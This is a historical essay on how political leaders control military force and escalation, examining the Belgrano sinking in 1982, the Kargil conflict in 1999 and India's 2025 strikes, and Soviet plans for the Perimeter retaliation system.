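Many officers who had served in Vietnam concluded that politicians should set a clear aim, provide enough force and then let commanders fight. Caspar Weinberger, President Ronald Reagan's secretary of defense, turned much of this into policy in a speech in November 1984, a year after a truck bomb had killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut. He proposed six tests for sending troops into combat:

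- A vital interest of the United States or its allies is at stake.
- The country commits itself wholeheartedly and intends to win.
- It has clear political and military objectives.
- It keeps reassessing whether its forces match those objectives.
- It can reasonably expect support from the public and Congress.
- Force is the last resort.

Weinberger's second test is hard to reconcile with controlling escalation. A leader who fears a wider war wants to take small steps and see how the opponent responds, as Johnson did. Weinberger's answer was to fight fewer wars, choosing only those that justified the risk of using full force.

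The Gulf War of 1991 seemed to prove him right. Air force planners called their first plan for bombing Iraq "Instant Thunder", to distinguish it from Rolling Thunder, and President George H. W. Bush promised that the troops would not fight with one hand tied behind their back. But he still intervened when there was a risk of escalation. When Iraq fired missiles at Israel to draw it into the war and split the American-led coalition, officials in Washington made commanders divert aircraft to hunt the launchers, though the commanders thought the missiles militarily unimportant. Officials in Washington also began reviewing targets in Baghdad after American bombs killed hundreds of civilians in a shelter there.

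Closer review returned in 1999, when President Bill Clinton and other NATO leaders examined sensitive targets in the air war over Kosovo. Their review did not prevent the worst mistake, an American bomber's strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had the right street address for the intended target, a Yugoslav agency, but used a faulty method to locate it on a map, and later checks did not catch the error. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, only for strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed over 50 such strikes, and he approved them all.

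Authority to approve strikes on suspected terrorists outside declared war zones has since moved back and forth between the White House and the military. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama personally approved every strike in Yemen and Somalia. Donald Trump relaxed the rules in 2017, Joe Biden brought back White House approval in 2021, and Pete Hegseth, Trump's secretary of defense, gave commanders more freedom again in early 2025. Yet Trump himself ordered the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

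The disputes over counter-terrorism strikes were mostly about civilian deaths and speed, because the targets had no powerful state backing them that might enter the war. Even a president who readily delegated those strikes kept the decision to attack another country for himself.

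## Thatcher's war cabinet and the sinking of the General Belgrano, 1982

On 2 May 1982 the British submarine HMS *Conqueror* torpedoed the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*, killing 323 people, almost half of the Argentines who died in the Falklands War. A month earlier, Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, and Britain had sent a fleet to retake them. When the torpedoes struck, the *Belgrano* was outside the exclusion zone Britain had declared around the islands and was sailing away from the British ships. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and a few colleagues had changed the rules of engagement that lunchtime to allow the attack.

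### A small cabinet and two chains of command

Thatcher set up a war cabinet on 6 April. Its other ministers were her deputy, William Whitelaw; the foreign secretary, Francis Pym; the defence secretary, John Nott; and Cecil Parkinson. The attorney general, Michael Havers, and the chief of the defence staff, Admiral Terence Lewin, also attended. Thatcher left out the chancellor of the exchequer because she did not want cost to limit the war. According to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, the group met 67 times in three months.

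Lewin briefed Thatcher every day and passed the ministers' intentions to Admiral John Fieldhouse, who ran the fleet from Northwood, near London. The heads of the three services answered ministers' questions but did not volunteer opinions. This arrangement left the staff at Northwood free to plan operations, but it made ministers depend heavily on Lewin for military advice.

The chain of command divided below Fieldhouse. Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward commanded the aircraft carriers and other surface ships in the South Atlantic, while Vice Admiral Peter Herbert commanded the nuclear-powered submarines from Northwood. Woodward had spent most of his career in submarines, but he could reach *Conqueror* only if Northwood put his message on the submarine broadcast.

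The Ministry of Defence kept a catalogue of possible rules for submarines and selected from it for an operation. In his letter *Falklands*, Nott's private secretary, Omand, explained the difference between the catalogue and the selected rules to Pym's private secretary, to clear up "any misunderstandings". Ministers sometimes settled the wording themselves. At a late-night meeting recorded in the Foreign Office's *Falklands* file, Thatcher, Whitelaw, Pym and Nott agreed that submarines inside the zone could attack any vessel "positively identified" as an Argentine warship, except submarines and auxiliaries.

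### The exclusion zone and the warning of 23 April

Britain's first exclusion zone, in force from 12 April, covered the sea within 200 nautical miles of the Falkland Islands. On 30 April Britain replaced it with a Total Exclusion Zone, which applied to all Argentine ships and aircraft. In both announcements, Britain reserved the right to take further measures in self-defence.

On 23 April, when the British ships were strung out across the Atlantic, the government had sent Argentina a separate warning through the Swiss embassy in Buenos Aires. *Letter to George Foulkes MP (General Belgrano)* (Thatcher, 1984) reprints the text, which said that "any approach" by Argentine warships or aircraft that could threaten the British mission would meet "the appropriate response". The warning had no geographical limit, and Britain circulated it at the United Nations. Lord Trefgarne, a defence minister,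 later relied on it when he told the House of Lords that the *Belgrano*'s captain was not entitled to assume he was safe outside the zone (Hansard, 1984).

Trefgarne was right about the text, but the warning was harder to interpret than the zone. Anyone could see on a chart whether a ship was inside the 200-mile circle. Outside it, Britain reserved the right to act against movements that it alone judged to be a threat. It was also debatable whether a ship sailing away was making an "approach".

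Ministers first used that freedom on 30 April, two days before they discussed the *Belgrano*. They decided that British forces could attack Argentina's only aircraft carrier, the *25 de Mayo*, anywhere on the high seas, including outside the zone, if it posed a military threat, and that no further warning was necessary. The next day, before leaving for Washington, Pym raised the need for a further warning. Thatcher denied that he or Havers had opposed the decision, but acknowledged that the matter had gone no further when fighting broke out.

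### The hunt on 1 and 2 May

The Argentine navy had divided its fleet. The carrier and a group of missile-armed frigates were north of the islands, and the *Belgrano* was to the south with two destroyers carrying Exocet anti-ship missiles. GCHQ had intercepted the Argentine battle plan in late April. The submarine *Conqueror*, sent to find the southern group, heard the group's tanker on the evening of 30 April and sighted the cruiser refuelling shortly before 2 pm on 1 May. (Times here are London time, four hours ahead of Buenos Aires and five ahead of Washington.) *Conqueror* tried to report the position but failed, and followed the ships.

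Argentine aircraft attacked the British fleet for much of that day. The Argentines mistakenly thought a landing was beginning, and Vice Admiral Juan Lombardo ordered an offensive. Skyhawk bombers from the carrier would strike at dawn, and the frigates would then attack damaged or scattered ships. The *Belgrano* group would stay south of Burdwood Bank, an area of shallow water, and fire missiles at British ships south of the islands, but only if the opportunity arose.

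The wind that night was too light for Skyhawks to take off with enough bombs and fuel, the British moved out of range, and no landing took place. Rear Admiral Allara, who commanded the Argentine fleet at sea, postponed the strike and sent his ships west. At about 9 am on 2 May the *Belgrano* reversed course. GCHQ maintains that the British did not learn of Allara's decision until after the sinking. According to an *Observer* report reproduced in the *Source Documents* of the Belgrano Inquiry, an archive kept by critics of the attack, GCHQ already had the recall order on 2 May.

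Woodward believed the two Argentine groups were closing on him from opposite sides. British submarines could not find the Argentine carrier, and he feared that *Conqueror* would lose track of the *Belgrano* if the cruiser crossed Burdwood Bank, where the submarine would have to come close to the surface. He thought his ships could shoot down five or six Skyhawks, but not if 16 Exocets arrived from the south-east at about the same time. If he lost either of his two carriers, Britain would have to abandon the operation.

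A rule change through the usual channels would take hours, so Woodward sent *Conqueror* a direct order to attack the *Belgrano* group, knowing that this exceeded his authority. Herbert's staff saw the signal on the satellite link and, as Woodward had expected, did not pass it on. The separate submarine command worked much as civilian custody of atomic bombs had under Truman, because in both cases the officer who wanted to act needed the cooperation of people who answered to someone else.

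The signal may have hurried the request along, but it did not bring the war cabinet together. GCHQ writes that the signal's real purpose was to bring about an emergency meeting of the war cabinet, and that it succeeded. However, Thatcher (1993), in *Decision to sink the Belgrano*, recalled that the ministers and the service chiefs often came to Chequers, her country house, for Sunday lunch and discussions.

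### The decision at Chequers

Thatcher called together Whitelaw, Nott, Parkinson, Havers, Lewin, Fieldhouse and Sir Antony Acland, the senior Foreign Office official, who stood in for Pym. No.10's *Falklands* record of the conversation is timed at 12.45 pm. The Guardian later described a 20-minute meeting in an ante-room, at which Lewin persuaded the ministers to change the rules.

Fieldhouse told ministers that *Conqueror* was shadowing the cruiser *General Belgrano* and might lose it, and that the carrier had already slipped away. Thatcher wrote that Woodward's concern and Fieldhouse's advice made it clear to her what she had to do. Ministers extended the rule they had made for the carrier to all Argentine warships on the high seas, within geographical limits that Hansard (1985) mentions. They did not tell Argentina or the United Nations about the change.

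Ministers kept the decision to allow attacks outside the exclusion zone and delegated the attack. Once they had changed the rules of engagement, *Conqueror*'s captain, Commander Christopher Wreford-Brown, could fire without asking again, whichever way the cruiser was heading. Kennedy had controlled the Cuban quarantine more closely, suspending all boardings when he heard that Soviet ships had turned back. But those ships were complying with his demand, while the *Belgrano* belonged to a fleet that had orders to attack.

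Northwood sent the new rule at 1.30 pm. Rough seas had damaged *Conqueror*'s radio mast in April, so the submarine only began receiving the message at around 3 pm and didn't have a clean copy until about 5. At 7.57 pm it fired three torpedoes from 1,400 yards, and two hit. Wreford-Brown had chosen the torpedoes, a Second World War design, for their large warheads.

The explosions cut the *Belgrano*'s electrical power, so it could not send a distress call. The destroyers continued west, dropping depth charges. By the time their crews realised what had happened, night had fallen, and worsening weather had scattered the life rafts. About 700 survivors drifted for roughly a day before they were rescued.

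### What ministers knew about the ship's course

When the ministers met at Chequers, the *Belgrano* had been heading away for nearly four hours. *Conqueror* reported this shortly after 3 pm, and Northwood received the report at 3.40. Senior naval officers there and at the Ministry of Defence saw it that afternoon but did not tell ministers. Thatcher argued in 1984 that the ship's course was irrelevant because it could have turned again and acted with the carrier.

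Ministers might have had time to reconsider. More than four hours passed between the arrival of the report and the attack, and the original order had taken about three and a half hours to get through in readable form. According to Weston's *Falklands* minute, Foreign Office officials suspected after the sinking that the military had exaggerated when it said it needed 12 hours to communicate with submarines. One of them, David Gillmore, remarked that the speed of transmission seemed to vary "in proportion to the aggressiveness of the instruction".

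Ministers would probably not have called off the attack even if they had known of the *Belgrano*'s turn. In 1985 the House of Commons Select Committee on Foreign Affairs concluded that the news would not have justified changing *Conqueror*'s orders, given ministers' assessment of Argentina's plans. NZPA's *Belgrano sinking 'justified'* reports the committee's view that failing to authorise the attack would have been a "dereliction of duty".

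Argentine naval officers have largely agreed that the Belgrano was a threat. Lombardo told the BBC in 1984 that his navy had been attempting a pincer movement and that he would have made the same decision in Britain's place. Admiral Enrique Molina Pico, a former head of the Argentine navy, wrote in 2005 that the ship's movement away was "only momentary" and that it remained a danger to the British.

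This evidence shows that the *Belgrano* was a legitimate military concern, but it does not show that the ship's course was irrelevant to the decision. Lombardo's order had given it a secondary role, and the carrier strike on which the plan depended was not going ahead, at least that day. Ministers had insisted on deciding whether to attack outside the zone. When naval officers withheld the report, they decided on ministers' behalf that the ship was as great a threat retreating as advancing.

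Critics also asked why, if the *Belgrano* was so dangerous, nobody had told Lewin and the war cabinet as soon as *Conqueror* found it. The Guardian wrote that the navy seemed to many observers in Whitehall to have wanted to "bounce" ministers into a decision. *Conqueror*'s failed attempts to report its sighting explain at least part of the delay.

The government made these suspicions worse. On 4 May Nott told the Commons that the submarine had detected the *Belgrano* at 8 pm on 2 May, when the cruiser was closing on British ships. *Conqueror* had actually been following the cruiser for more than a day, and the cruiser was moving away. Nott had changed the word "attacked" in his brief to "detected", and other mistakes came from the submarine's hurried first report. The government took years to correct the record fully. The Commons committee accused ministers of "excessive caution" in releasing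 information but cleared them of deliberately misleading Parliament.

### The Peruvian peace plan

Tam Dalyell, a Labour member of Parliament, made the most serious accusation against Thatcher, that she had the *Belgrano* sunk to wreck a Peruvian peace plan. In *Thatcher's Torpedo*, Dalyell (1983) also disputed the claim that the cruiser was taking part in a coordinated attack on the British fleet.

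The plan came from a telephone conversation on 1 May between Peru's president, Fernando Belaúnde, and Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state. Belaúnde recalled, in a passage from Lawrence Freedman's official British history of the war, that he had asked Haig to dictate the essential points from Britain's viewpoint and had told him what Argentina could not accept. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Peru to the Department of State* (1982) gives the seven points they agreed on:

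- an immediate ceasefire
- withdrawal of both sides' forces
- temporary government of the islands by third parties
- recognition that the two governments had conflicting claims
- account to be taken of the islanders' views and interests
- a contact group of Brazil, Peru, West Germany and the United States
- a final settlement by 30 April 1983

Declassified American telegrams, set beside Thatcher's chronology and *Conqueror*'s log, show how the diplomacy and the attack overlapped.

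| London time | British operations | Peruvian plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May, 10.04 am | | Haig tells Belaúnde he will show the text to Pym that day if Argentina agrees to it |
| About 1 pm | Ministers widen the rules of engagement | |
| 3 pm | *Conqueror* begins to receive the new rule | Haig is due to meet Pym in Washington |
| 4 pm | | Belaúnde reports that Argentina accepts the plan "in general" but insists on two changes |
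| 7.57 pm | *Conqueror* fires | |
| About 10.30 pm | | Belaúnde tells Argentina's foreign minister that Pym seems ready to accept the plan's structure |
| 11.15 pm | | First word of the plan reaches London from Washington |
| 3 May, 4.45 am | | Belaúnde reports that Argentina has ended the talks because of the sinking |

If the times are right, the ministers at Chequers had not yet heard of the peace plan and so could not have been trying to wreck it. The journalists Arthur Gavshon and Desmond Rice disputed that the ministers were unaware of it. The Belgrano Inquiry's *The Peruvian Peace Plan* quotes their interview with the Peruvian diplomat Javier Arias Stella. He said that he had telephoned Charles Wallace, the British ambassador in Lima, several times from midday on 1 May until well into the next day, and had the "clear impression" that Wallace was keeping London informed. But this was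 only an impression, and a message to the Foreign Office might not have reached the ministers while they were at lunch at Chequers.

Labour members of the Commons committee called the link between the Peruvian peace plan and the sinking "still an open question" in a minority report, which the committee rejected by six votes to four. Documents released since then support the majority's view. US State Department records show that at about 10 am Haig was still waiting for Argentina's agreement before presenting the text to Pym, which is consistent with ministers' denials that they knew of the plan when they ordered the attack.

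The plan was not close to a settlement either. Argentina's two changes concerned the islanders' status and the removal of the United States from the contact group. The US State Department said that the Argentine foreign minister was "noncommittal" when Belaúnde pressed him that evening. Neither man seems to have known about the *Belgrano*, since Belaúnde was still attributing the absence of fighting that day to the negotiations. According to NZPA-Reuter, he later told *Newsweek* that the two sides had been very close to a settlement, but that the document was "not quite acceptable" to Argentina.

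Using leaked documents, the journalists Duncan Campbell and John Rentoul made a more plausible criticism than Dalyell's. They argued in *Belgrano Papers* that a war cabinet "largely dominated by military advice" had opted for an all-out attack on Argentine forces days before the sinking. "All-out" is an overstatement, because the carrier rule of 30 April required a threat. But ministers approved what the military asked for on both 30 April and 2 May, the second time quickly and without their foreign secretary.

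Political leaders usually know more about the diplomacy than their commanders do, but the ministers at Chequers lacked this advantage. When they authorised the attack that would end the Peruvian plan, their colleague Pym was only about to learn of the plan in Washington.

### The fleet's withdrawal and the loss of HMS Sheffield

After the sinking, Argentina's major warships stayed within 12 miles of the coast for the rest of the war. Its aircraft carrier, which had worried ministers more than the *Belgrano*, did not threaten the British fleet again.

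The war remained dangerous for the British because Argentina still had aircraft on the mainland. On 4 May they hit the destroyer HMS *Sheffield* with an Exocet missile, killing 20 of its crew, and the ship later sank. Argentina had already sent two Exocet-armed jets against the British fleet on 2 May, calling off the attack when refuelling failed, so the strike on *Sheffield* was not necessarily retaliation for the sinking of the *Belgrano*. The Argentine navy's withdrawal removed one threat, but the air attacks would probably have continued anyway.

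Britain also lost diplomatic support because of the deaths on the *Belgrano*. Ireland called for a UN Security Council meeting, and its defence minister described Britain as "the aggressor", while West Germany pressed for a ceasefire. On 4 May Haig implored the British ambassador to accept the seven-point plan. Argentina turned to the United Nations instead. Belaúnde told Haig that the Argentine junta's confidence had soared after the attack on *Sheffield*, according to the Foreign Office's *Falklands* telegram.

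The rules still forbade British submarines to attack inside territorial waters. Late in May *Conqueror*'s crew learned that an Argentine destroyer was moving north along the coast, inside those waters. Wreford-Brown took the submarine into the Gulf of San Matías, hoping that the destroyer would cut across open water. He never found it, and left on 7 June.

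## India, Pakistan and the limits set in the Kargil conflict, 1999

In the spring of 1999 Pakistani soldiers secretly occupied mountain heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control, the military line that divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons a year earlier. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, ordered his forces to drive the intruders out but forbade them to cross the Line. The fighting ended in late July, after Indian troops had retaken most of the heights and Pakistan had withdrawn from the rest. Pakistanis still dispute how much their prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, knew about the operation when it began.

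### The occupation of the heights

The heights overlook the town of Kargil and the highway that supplies Indian troops on the Siachen glacier. The Indian army left many of its outposts on the heights empty in winter, some at 18,000 feet. *Airpower at 18,000’* (Lambeth, 2012), an American study of the air war, states that Pakistani troops had occupied about 130 of them before local shepherds noticed on 3 May. Indian sources estimated the force at 1,500 to 2,000 men. Many wore civilian clothes, and the planners broadcast fake radio traffic to make the operation sound like the work of Islamist militants whom Pakistan did not control.

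General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's army chief, planned the operation with a few other generals. In February, while they were preparing it, Vajpayee travelled to Lahore and signed a declaration with Sharif committing both countries to peace. Lambeth infers that the generals expected Pakistan's nuclear weapons to discourage a strong Indian response. They probably also expected foreign governments to stop the fighting within a week, while Pakistan still held the ground.

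### The order not to cross

The Indian army asked for air support almost at once. Sukumaran (2003), in *The 1962 India-China War and Kargil 1999*, dates the first request to 7 May, and USI of India dates a request for attack helicopters to 8 May. The government did not approve air attacks until 25 May.

Air Chief Marshal Anil Tipnis, who led the air force, caused part of this delay. In *25 Years of Kargil*, he recalls that the army's vice-chief thought the services could decide to use armed helicopters themselves. Tipnis insisted on asking the government first, because air attacks are more visible than artillery fire and Pakistan might respond anywhere along the border. He also thought the helicopters would be easy to shoot down. A former army vice-chief later criticized Tipnis for holding up support that soldiers urgently needed. His insistence on a civilian decision differs from most cases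 in this history, in which officers resented having to ask permission.

The Cabinet Committee on Security, the senior ministers who oversee defence, considered using air power on 18 May. Jaswant Singh, the external affairs minister, said that this would internationalise the dispute. The committee refused air power for the time being but let ground troops chase intruders within the area of the fighting. A week later General Ved Malik, the head of the army, told ministers how serious the situation was, and Vajpayee ordered air attacks to start the next morning. Tipnis asked whether his aircraft could cross the Line of Control while attacking targets on the Indian side, and Vajpayee replied, "Please don't cross the LoC."

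The rule predated that meeting. *Kargil 1999* (Bhonsle, 2009) cites Malik's memoir, which credits it to Singh and to Brajesh Mishra, the national security adviser. An officer who accompanied Vajpayee to Kargil recalls, in an article on Magzter, that the committee adopted the rule while intelligence reports still described the intruders as militants. He says the main reason was that both countries now had nuclear weapons. Ministers kept the rule after they learned that India was fighting Pakistani regulars, and by then it also helped India diplomatically by making clear that Pakistan was the aggressor. Brookings' *20 years after Kargil* (2019) reports that a panel including Malik agreed that the restraint had hurt operations but had repaired India's image after the nuclear tests.

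Within hours of receiving the order, Tipnis made an exception to it. He told his fighter pilots that they could pursue Pakistani aircraft across the Line if those aircraft engaged them. He had not asked the committee about this because, he wrote, "it was not the right moment to do so", and he took comfort from the permission ministers had given the ground troops. Vajpayee therefore believed his limit was absolute when it was not. The pilots never used the exception. Pakistani F-16s usually stayed 10 to 20 miles behind the Line, and although fighters from the two sides sometimes locked their radars on each other, none fired.

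### What the limit cost

The rule against crossing the Line of Control left Indian pilots very little room. Singh recalled that they had only two narrow flight corridors and that nothing on the ground marked the Line. They often had to attack from inefficient or unsafe directions. Pakistan's supply base at Skardu, 108 miles from Kargil, was out of bounds, much as the port of Haiphong had been for American pilots in Vietnam. Tipnis said in 2019 that the air force could have done the job better with freedom of action, according to The Weekend Leader's *Vajpayee was firm on not crossing LoC during Kargil*.

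The limits were hardest on the infantry, which had to climb towards dug-in defenders. By an official count, 471 Indian soldiers died and 1,060 were wounded. Lambeth argues that bombing the supply bases across the Line of Control could have made these frontal assaults unnecessary but might have brought Pakistan's air force into the war. Nobody can say how many lives the bombing would have saved on balance.

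The rule contributed much less to India's aircraft losses. On the second day of air attacks, a MiG-27's engine failed after its pilot fired rockets outside the permitted limits, and a missile hit a MiG-21 whose pilot had flown low to look for him. The next day another missile brought down an armed helicopter that carried no decoy flares, killing its crew of four. Tipnis had agreed to use helicopters against his own judgement after Malik angrily walked out of a discussion about them. That loss resulted from a quarrel between the services rather than from political restrictions.

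After those three days India lost no more aircraft in combat, although the Pakistanis fired more than 100 missiles during the war. Pilots now stayed 6,000 to 8,000 feet above the ridges. At that height their bombs were less accurate, and their turns were so wide that they could not reach some targets without crossing the Line. The air force adapted by using handheld satellite-navigation sets and, later, Mirage fighters with better aiming systems. On 17 June Mirages destroyed the intruders' main supply camp, which was on the Indian side. Ganguly and Warren (2025), in *Escalation Risks Rising?*, point out that the war lasted almost three months, which gave the air force time to learn from its mistakes.

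Even a strict limit did not remove the danger of an accident. Indian press reports later claimed that on 24 June the pilots of an Indian aircraft came close to bombing a position just across the Line, unaware that Sharif and Musharraf were visiting troops there.

### Leaving the next step open

Vajpayee's government announced that India would not cross the Line, and he repeated this in a speech in Chennai. Malik asked him to stop saying so. According to The Week's *Ex-Army chief told Vajpayee to avoid disclosing policy of not crossing LoC* (2019), Malik said he would obey the order, but that if he could not clear the heights he would have to cross somewhere else, and would then come back for permission. Vajpayee nodded without speaking. That evening Mishra told a television interviewer that the policy held today, but "We don't know about tomorrow."

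Malik had a plan for that case. He told StratNews Global that the army was ready to launch an offensive, possibly with its 6th Mountain Division, if the committee approved. The committee never had to decide, because the infantry began to win in mid-June.

A leader who announces a limit reassures the opponent that the war will stay small, but also reveals which of the opponent's bases are safe from attack. Mishra's remark kept some of that reassurance but made Pakistan less certain that its bases were safe. The Kargil Review Committee, which the government set up to examine the war, wanted India to go further next time. Bhonsle quotes its recommendation that India declare in advance that it would answer any deliberate violation of the Line "in a manner, time and place of India's choosing".

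### What Sharif knew

Sharif blamed the operation on Musharraf and "just two or three of his cronies", according to New World Encyclopedia's *Kargil War*. Musharraf replied that the army had briefed Sharif 15 days before Vajpayee came to Lahore. His memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006), lists several briefings, beginning at Skardu in January. The Pakistani journalist Nasim Zehra's account in *From Kargil to the Coup* (2018) is closer to Sharif's. She writes that the generals first briefed him fully on 17 May, after their troops had been across the Line of Control for weeks and India had found them.

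These accounts may be partly compatible. Sharif could have heard in the winter that the army was strengthening its positions or helping militants in Kashmir without understanding that soldiers would seize and hold Indian outposts. Peter Lavoy, who edited *Asymmetric Warfare in South Asia* (2009), a collection of studies of the war, accuses the planners of wishful thinking. If they expected an easy victory, they had little reason to dwell on the risks when they talked to Sharif.

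Pakistan has never published an official inquiry that might settle the matter. But even in Musharraf's version, the generals had already begun to carry out the plan when Sharif heard about it. This is an extreme case of commanders knowing more than civilian leaders, because the army may have hidden or played down the decision to start the fighting.

### Blair House and the missile report

Sharif's army was losing ground when he asked to see President Bill Clinton and flew to Washington on 3 July. They met the next day at Blair House, the president's guest house. Bruce Riedel, Clinton's adviser on South Asia, took notes at the summit. In *Farewell, Sandy Berger, the Clinton Man Who Stopped Armageddon*, Riedel (2015) recalls that Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, told Clinton before the meeting that he had one chance to stop two nuclear-armed states from escalating towards disaster.

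Clinton compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis. When he began to say what would happen if either side used even one bomb, Sharif finished the sentence: "it would be a catastrophe." Clinton had a press statement ready that put all the blame on Pakistan, according to the book extract in Outlook India's *Excerpts*. Sharif agreed to restore the Line, which meant withdrawing. Riedel thought Sharif "wanted desperately" to find a way out that would give him some political cover.

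Riedel also said that Pakistan's military had prepared nuclear-tipped missiles for use against a possible Indian attack and that Clinton told Sharif this, according to Dawn's *N-missiles had been readied for launch*. In Riedel's fuller account, Sharif seemed taken aback and denied ordering any such preparations. Musharraf dismissed the story in his memoir, writing that Pakistan had no operational means of delivering a nuclear weapon in 1999.

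Riedel was present when Clinton met Sharif, so his evidence is stronger on what Clinton said than on what was happening at Pakistan's missile bases. For the latter, he relied on intelligence that the United States has not published in full. Musharraf would have known the truth, but he had good reason to deny that he had taken such a risk.

The army carried out Sharif's promise to withdraw the Pakistani troops. In October, Sharif tried to dismiss Musharraf, and the army overthrew him.

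### Limits and an uncertain chain of command

According to Dawn, Riedel later wrote that it was unclear during the crisis who was making the decisions in Islamabad. This uncertainty made it harder for India to use its restraint as a signal.

By staying on its side of the Line of Control, India was offering to keep the war small if Pakistan did the same. Such an offer works best if its recipient controls the opposing forces. If Sharif was in charge, India's restraint gave him time to back down without humiliation, but if Musharraf was, he could take it as proof that his gamble was working and his bases were safe.

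India also had to interpret Pakistan's response. A report that Pakistani crews had moved missiles out of storage might have reflected a threat from Sharif, a precaution the army had taken without telling him, or only a rumour. India could have answered a threat by addressing Sharif, but that would have achieved nothing if he did not know about the movement. Kennedy faced a similar problem when a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba, but he could at least assume that Khrushchev could order the missiles home.

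As long as Sharif's government maintained its cover story that the men on the heights were militants, it could not openly promise to restrain or recall them.

India's limit still had some effect because it was simple. Pakistani officers could see on radar whether Indian aircraft were crossing the Line of Control, regardless of what they knew about politics in either capital. Pakistan's air force stayed out of the fighting, whoever made that decision. The limit helped keep the war from spreading, but ending the war required someone in Pakistan who could order the troops home. Clinton had to find out at Blair House whether Sharif could do so.

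### "Operational freedom" in May 2025

India gradually abandoned the limit it had observed in 1999. In February 2019, after a suicide bombing in Kashmir, Indian aircraft struck a target at Balakot, inside Pakistan. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed a group linked to Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant organisation based in Pakistan. A week later, according to government officials quoted in the Indian press, Prime Minister Narendra Modi gave the armed forces "complete operational freedom" to decide how and when to respond and what to target.

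Modi limited this freedom by restricting targets, whereas Vajpayee in 1999 had restricted where his forces could fight. When India attacked nine sites early on 7 May, its pilots could strike targets connected with militant groups but not Pakistani military installations, including air defences. Ganguly and Warren add that, by some accounts, India's most advanced jets did not carry long-range air-to-air missiles. The government announced that the strikes were non-escalatory and had hit no military facilities.

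Pakistan's air force fought back this time. Ganguly and Warren estimate that India lost at least four aircraft, including at least one French-built Rafale. In June Captain Shiv Kumar, India's defence attaché in Jakarta, told a seminar that India had lost aircraft only because political leaders had forbidden attacks on military sites and air defences. The Indian embassy said that the media had taken him out of context and that he had meant that India's armed forces serve under civilian leaders, unlike those of some neighbouring countries. In August the head of the air force, Air Chief Marshal A. P. Singh, said that the government had not restricted his service and that any constraints had been self-imposed.

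The course of the fighting partly supports Kumar. Over the next two days India attacked Pakistani air defences with drones and missiles, and on the night of 9 May it struck at least six airbases, apparently without losing another aircraft. General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer, acknowledged the early losses and said his forces had corrected their tactics. But the fighting stopped on 10 May, too soon to tell whether Pakistan would have adapted too.

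"Only" is also too strong. Ganguly and Warren note that the Indian air force worked under similar restrictions in 1999 and lost fewer aircraft. They attribute most of the difference to Pakistan's new Chinese fighters and missiles. Debris from Chinese air-to-air missiles at several crash sites suggests that fighters shot down some of the Indian jets. Attacking radars and missile batteries on the ground might not have stopped those fighters. The same political limit can lead to heavier losses once an opponent has better weapons.

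Both air forces stayed on their own side of the Line of Control throughout the May 2025 conflict, but long-range missiles had made this a much smaller concession than in 1999. Ganguly and Warren expect India to attack air defences at the start of the next conflict. That would protect its pilots, but it would begin the war at a higher level of escalation and might disable radars that Pakistan also uses to warn of a nuclear attack. Political pressure also favours less restraint. *Restraint as a Successful Strategic Tool in Kargil Conflict 1999* (2025), published by CLAWS, an Indian military research centre, defends India's restraint in 1999 but reports that the public and the security establishment found the May 2025 ceasefire unacceptable.

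### Pakistan's new chain of command

The confusion about who controlled Pakistan's forces returned briefly on 10 May 2025. The military said the prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif (Nawaz's younger brother), had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that oversees the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said no meeting had taken place or was planned. Foreign governments had to guess whether this was a nuclear warning, a bluff or a misunderstanding between ministers and generals.

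Six months later Pakistan changed its constitution. The 27th Amendment, in force since 13 November 2025, makes the army chief also chief of defence forces, above the navy and air force, and abolished the separate post of chairman of the joint chiefs. It also created a commander of the National Strategic Command, who must come from the army and is appointed by the prime minister on the army chief's recommendation. Field marshals keep their rank for life and have lifelong immunity from prosecution. The only serving field marshal, Asim Munir, had led the army during the May fighting and became the first chief of defence forces in December.

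The prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority, so a civilian formally presides over decisions on nuclear use. But he now chooses the commander of the nuclear forces from the army chief's nominees, and the rival top military post no longer exists. An opponent judging a Pakistani promise or threat has less reason than in 1999 to wonder which general commands the forces, but more reason to doubt an assurance the prime minister gives without the army chief's consent.

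## The Soviet Perimeter system and the people kept inside it

Soviet planners worried that an American attack could kill everyone entitled to order retaliation, and that the surviving missiles might then stay in their silos. They devised Perimeter, a system that would let officers in a protected command post give the order by launching rockets that broadcast it to the silos.

Soviet engineers designed a machine that would have launched the missiles by itself, but the evidence suggests that it never went into service. Western writers often call Perimeter the Dead Hand and describe it as such a machine.

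### The fear of decapitation

Soviet leaders had always tightly controlled nuclear weapons. The arms researcher Pavel Podvig writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that for the first decade industry stored and assembled the bombs, and the military received them only when necessary. When engineers later designed a control system for the missile force, they aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact.

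Soviet designers also faced the always/never dilemma. General Andrian Danilevich, who wrote on strategy for the General Staff, recalled in an interview published by the National Security Archive that once the designers had made sure nobody could launch a missile without orders, they took up "the opposite question" of how to guarantee a launch.

The Soviet Union had good reason to doubt that its orders would get through. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who chaired the rocket forces' committee on science and technology, complained that only one military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. He calculated that after an all-out attack the country could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles. Two research institutes estimated 6 and 10 per cent.

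In the early 1980s NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany. In January 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told a West German politician that the missiles could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for a missile fired from America. That October his defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, called the new NATO missiles weapons for a "decapitation strike". These remarks come from documents collected by the National Security Archive (2018). The United States gave the Pershing's range as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet specialists estimated 2,500.

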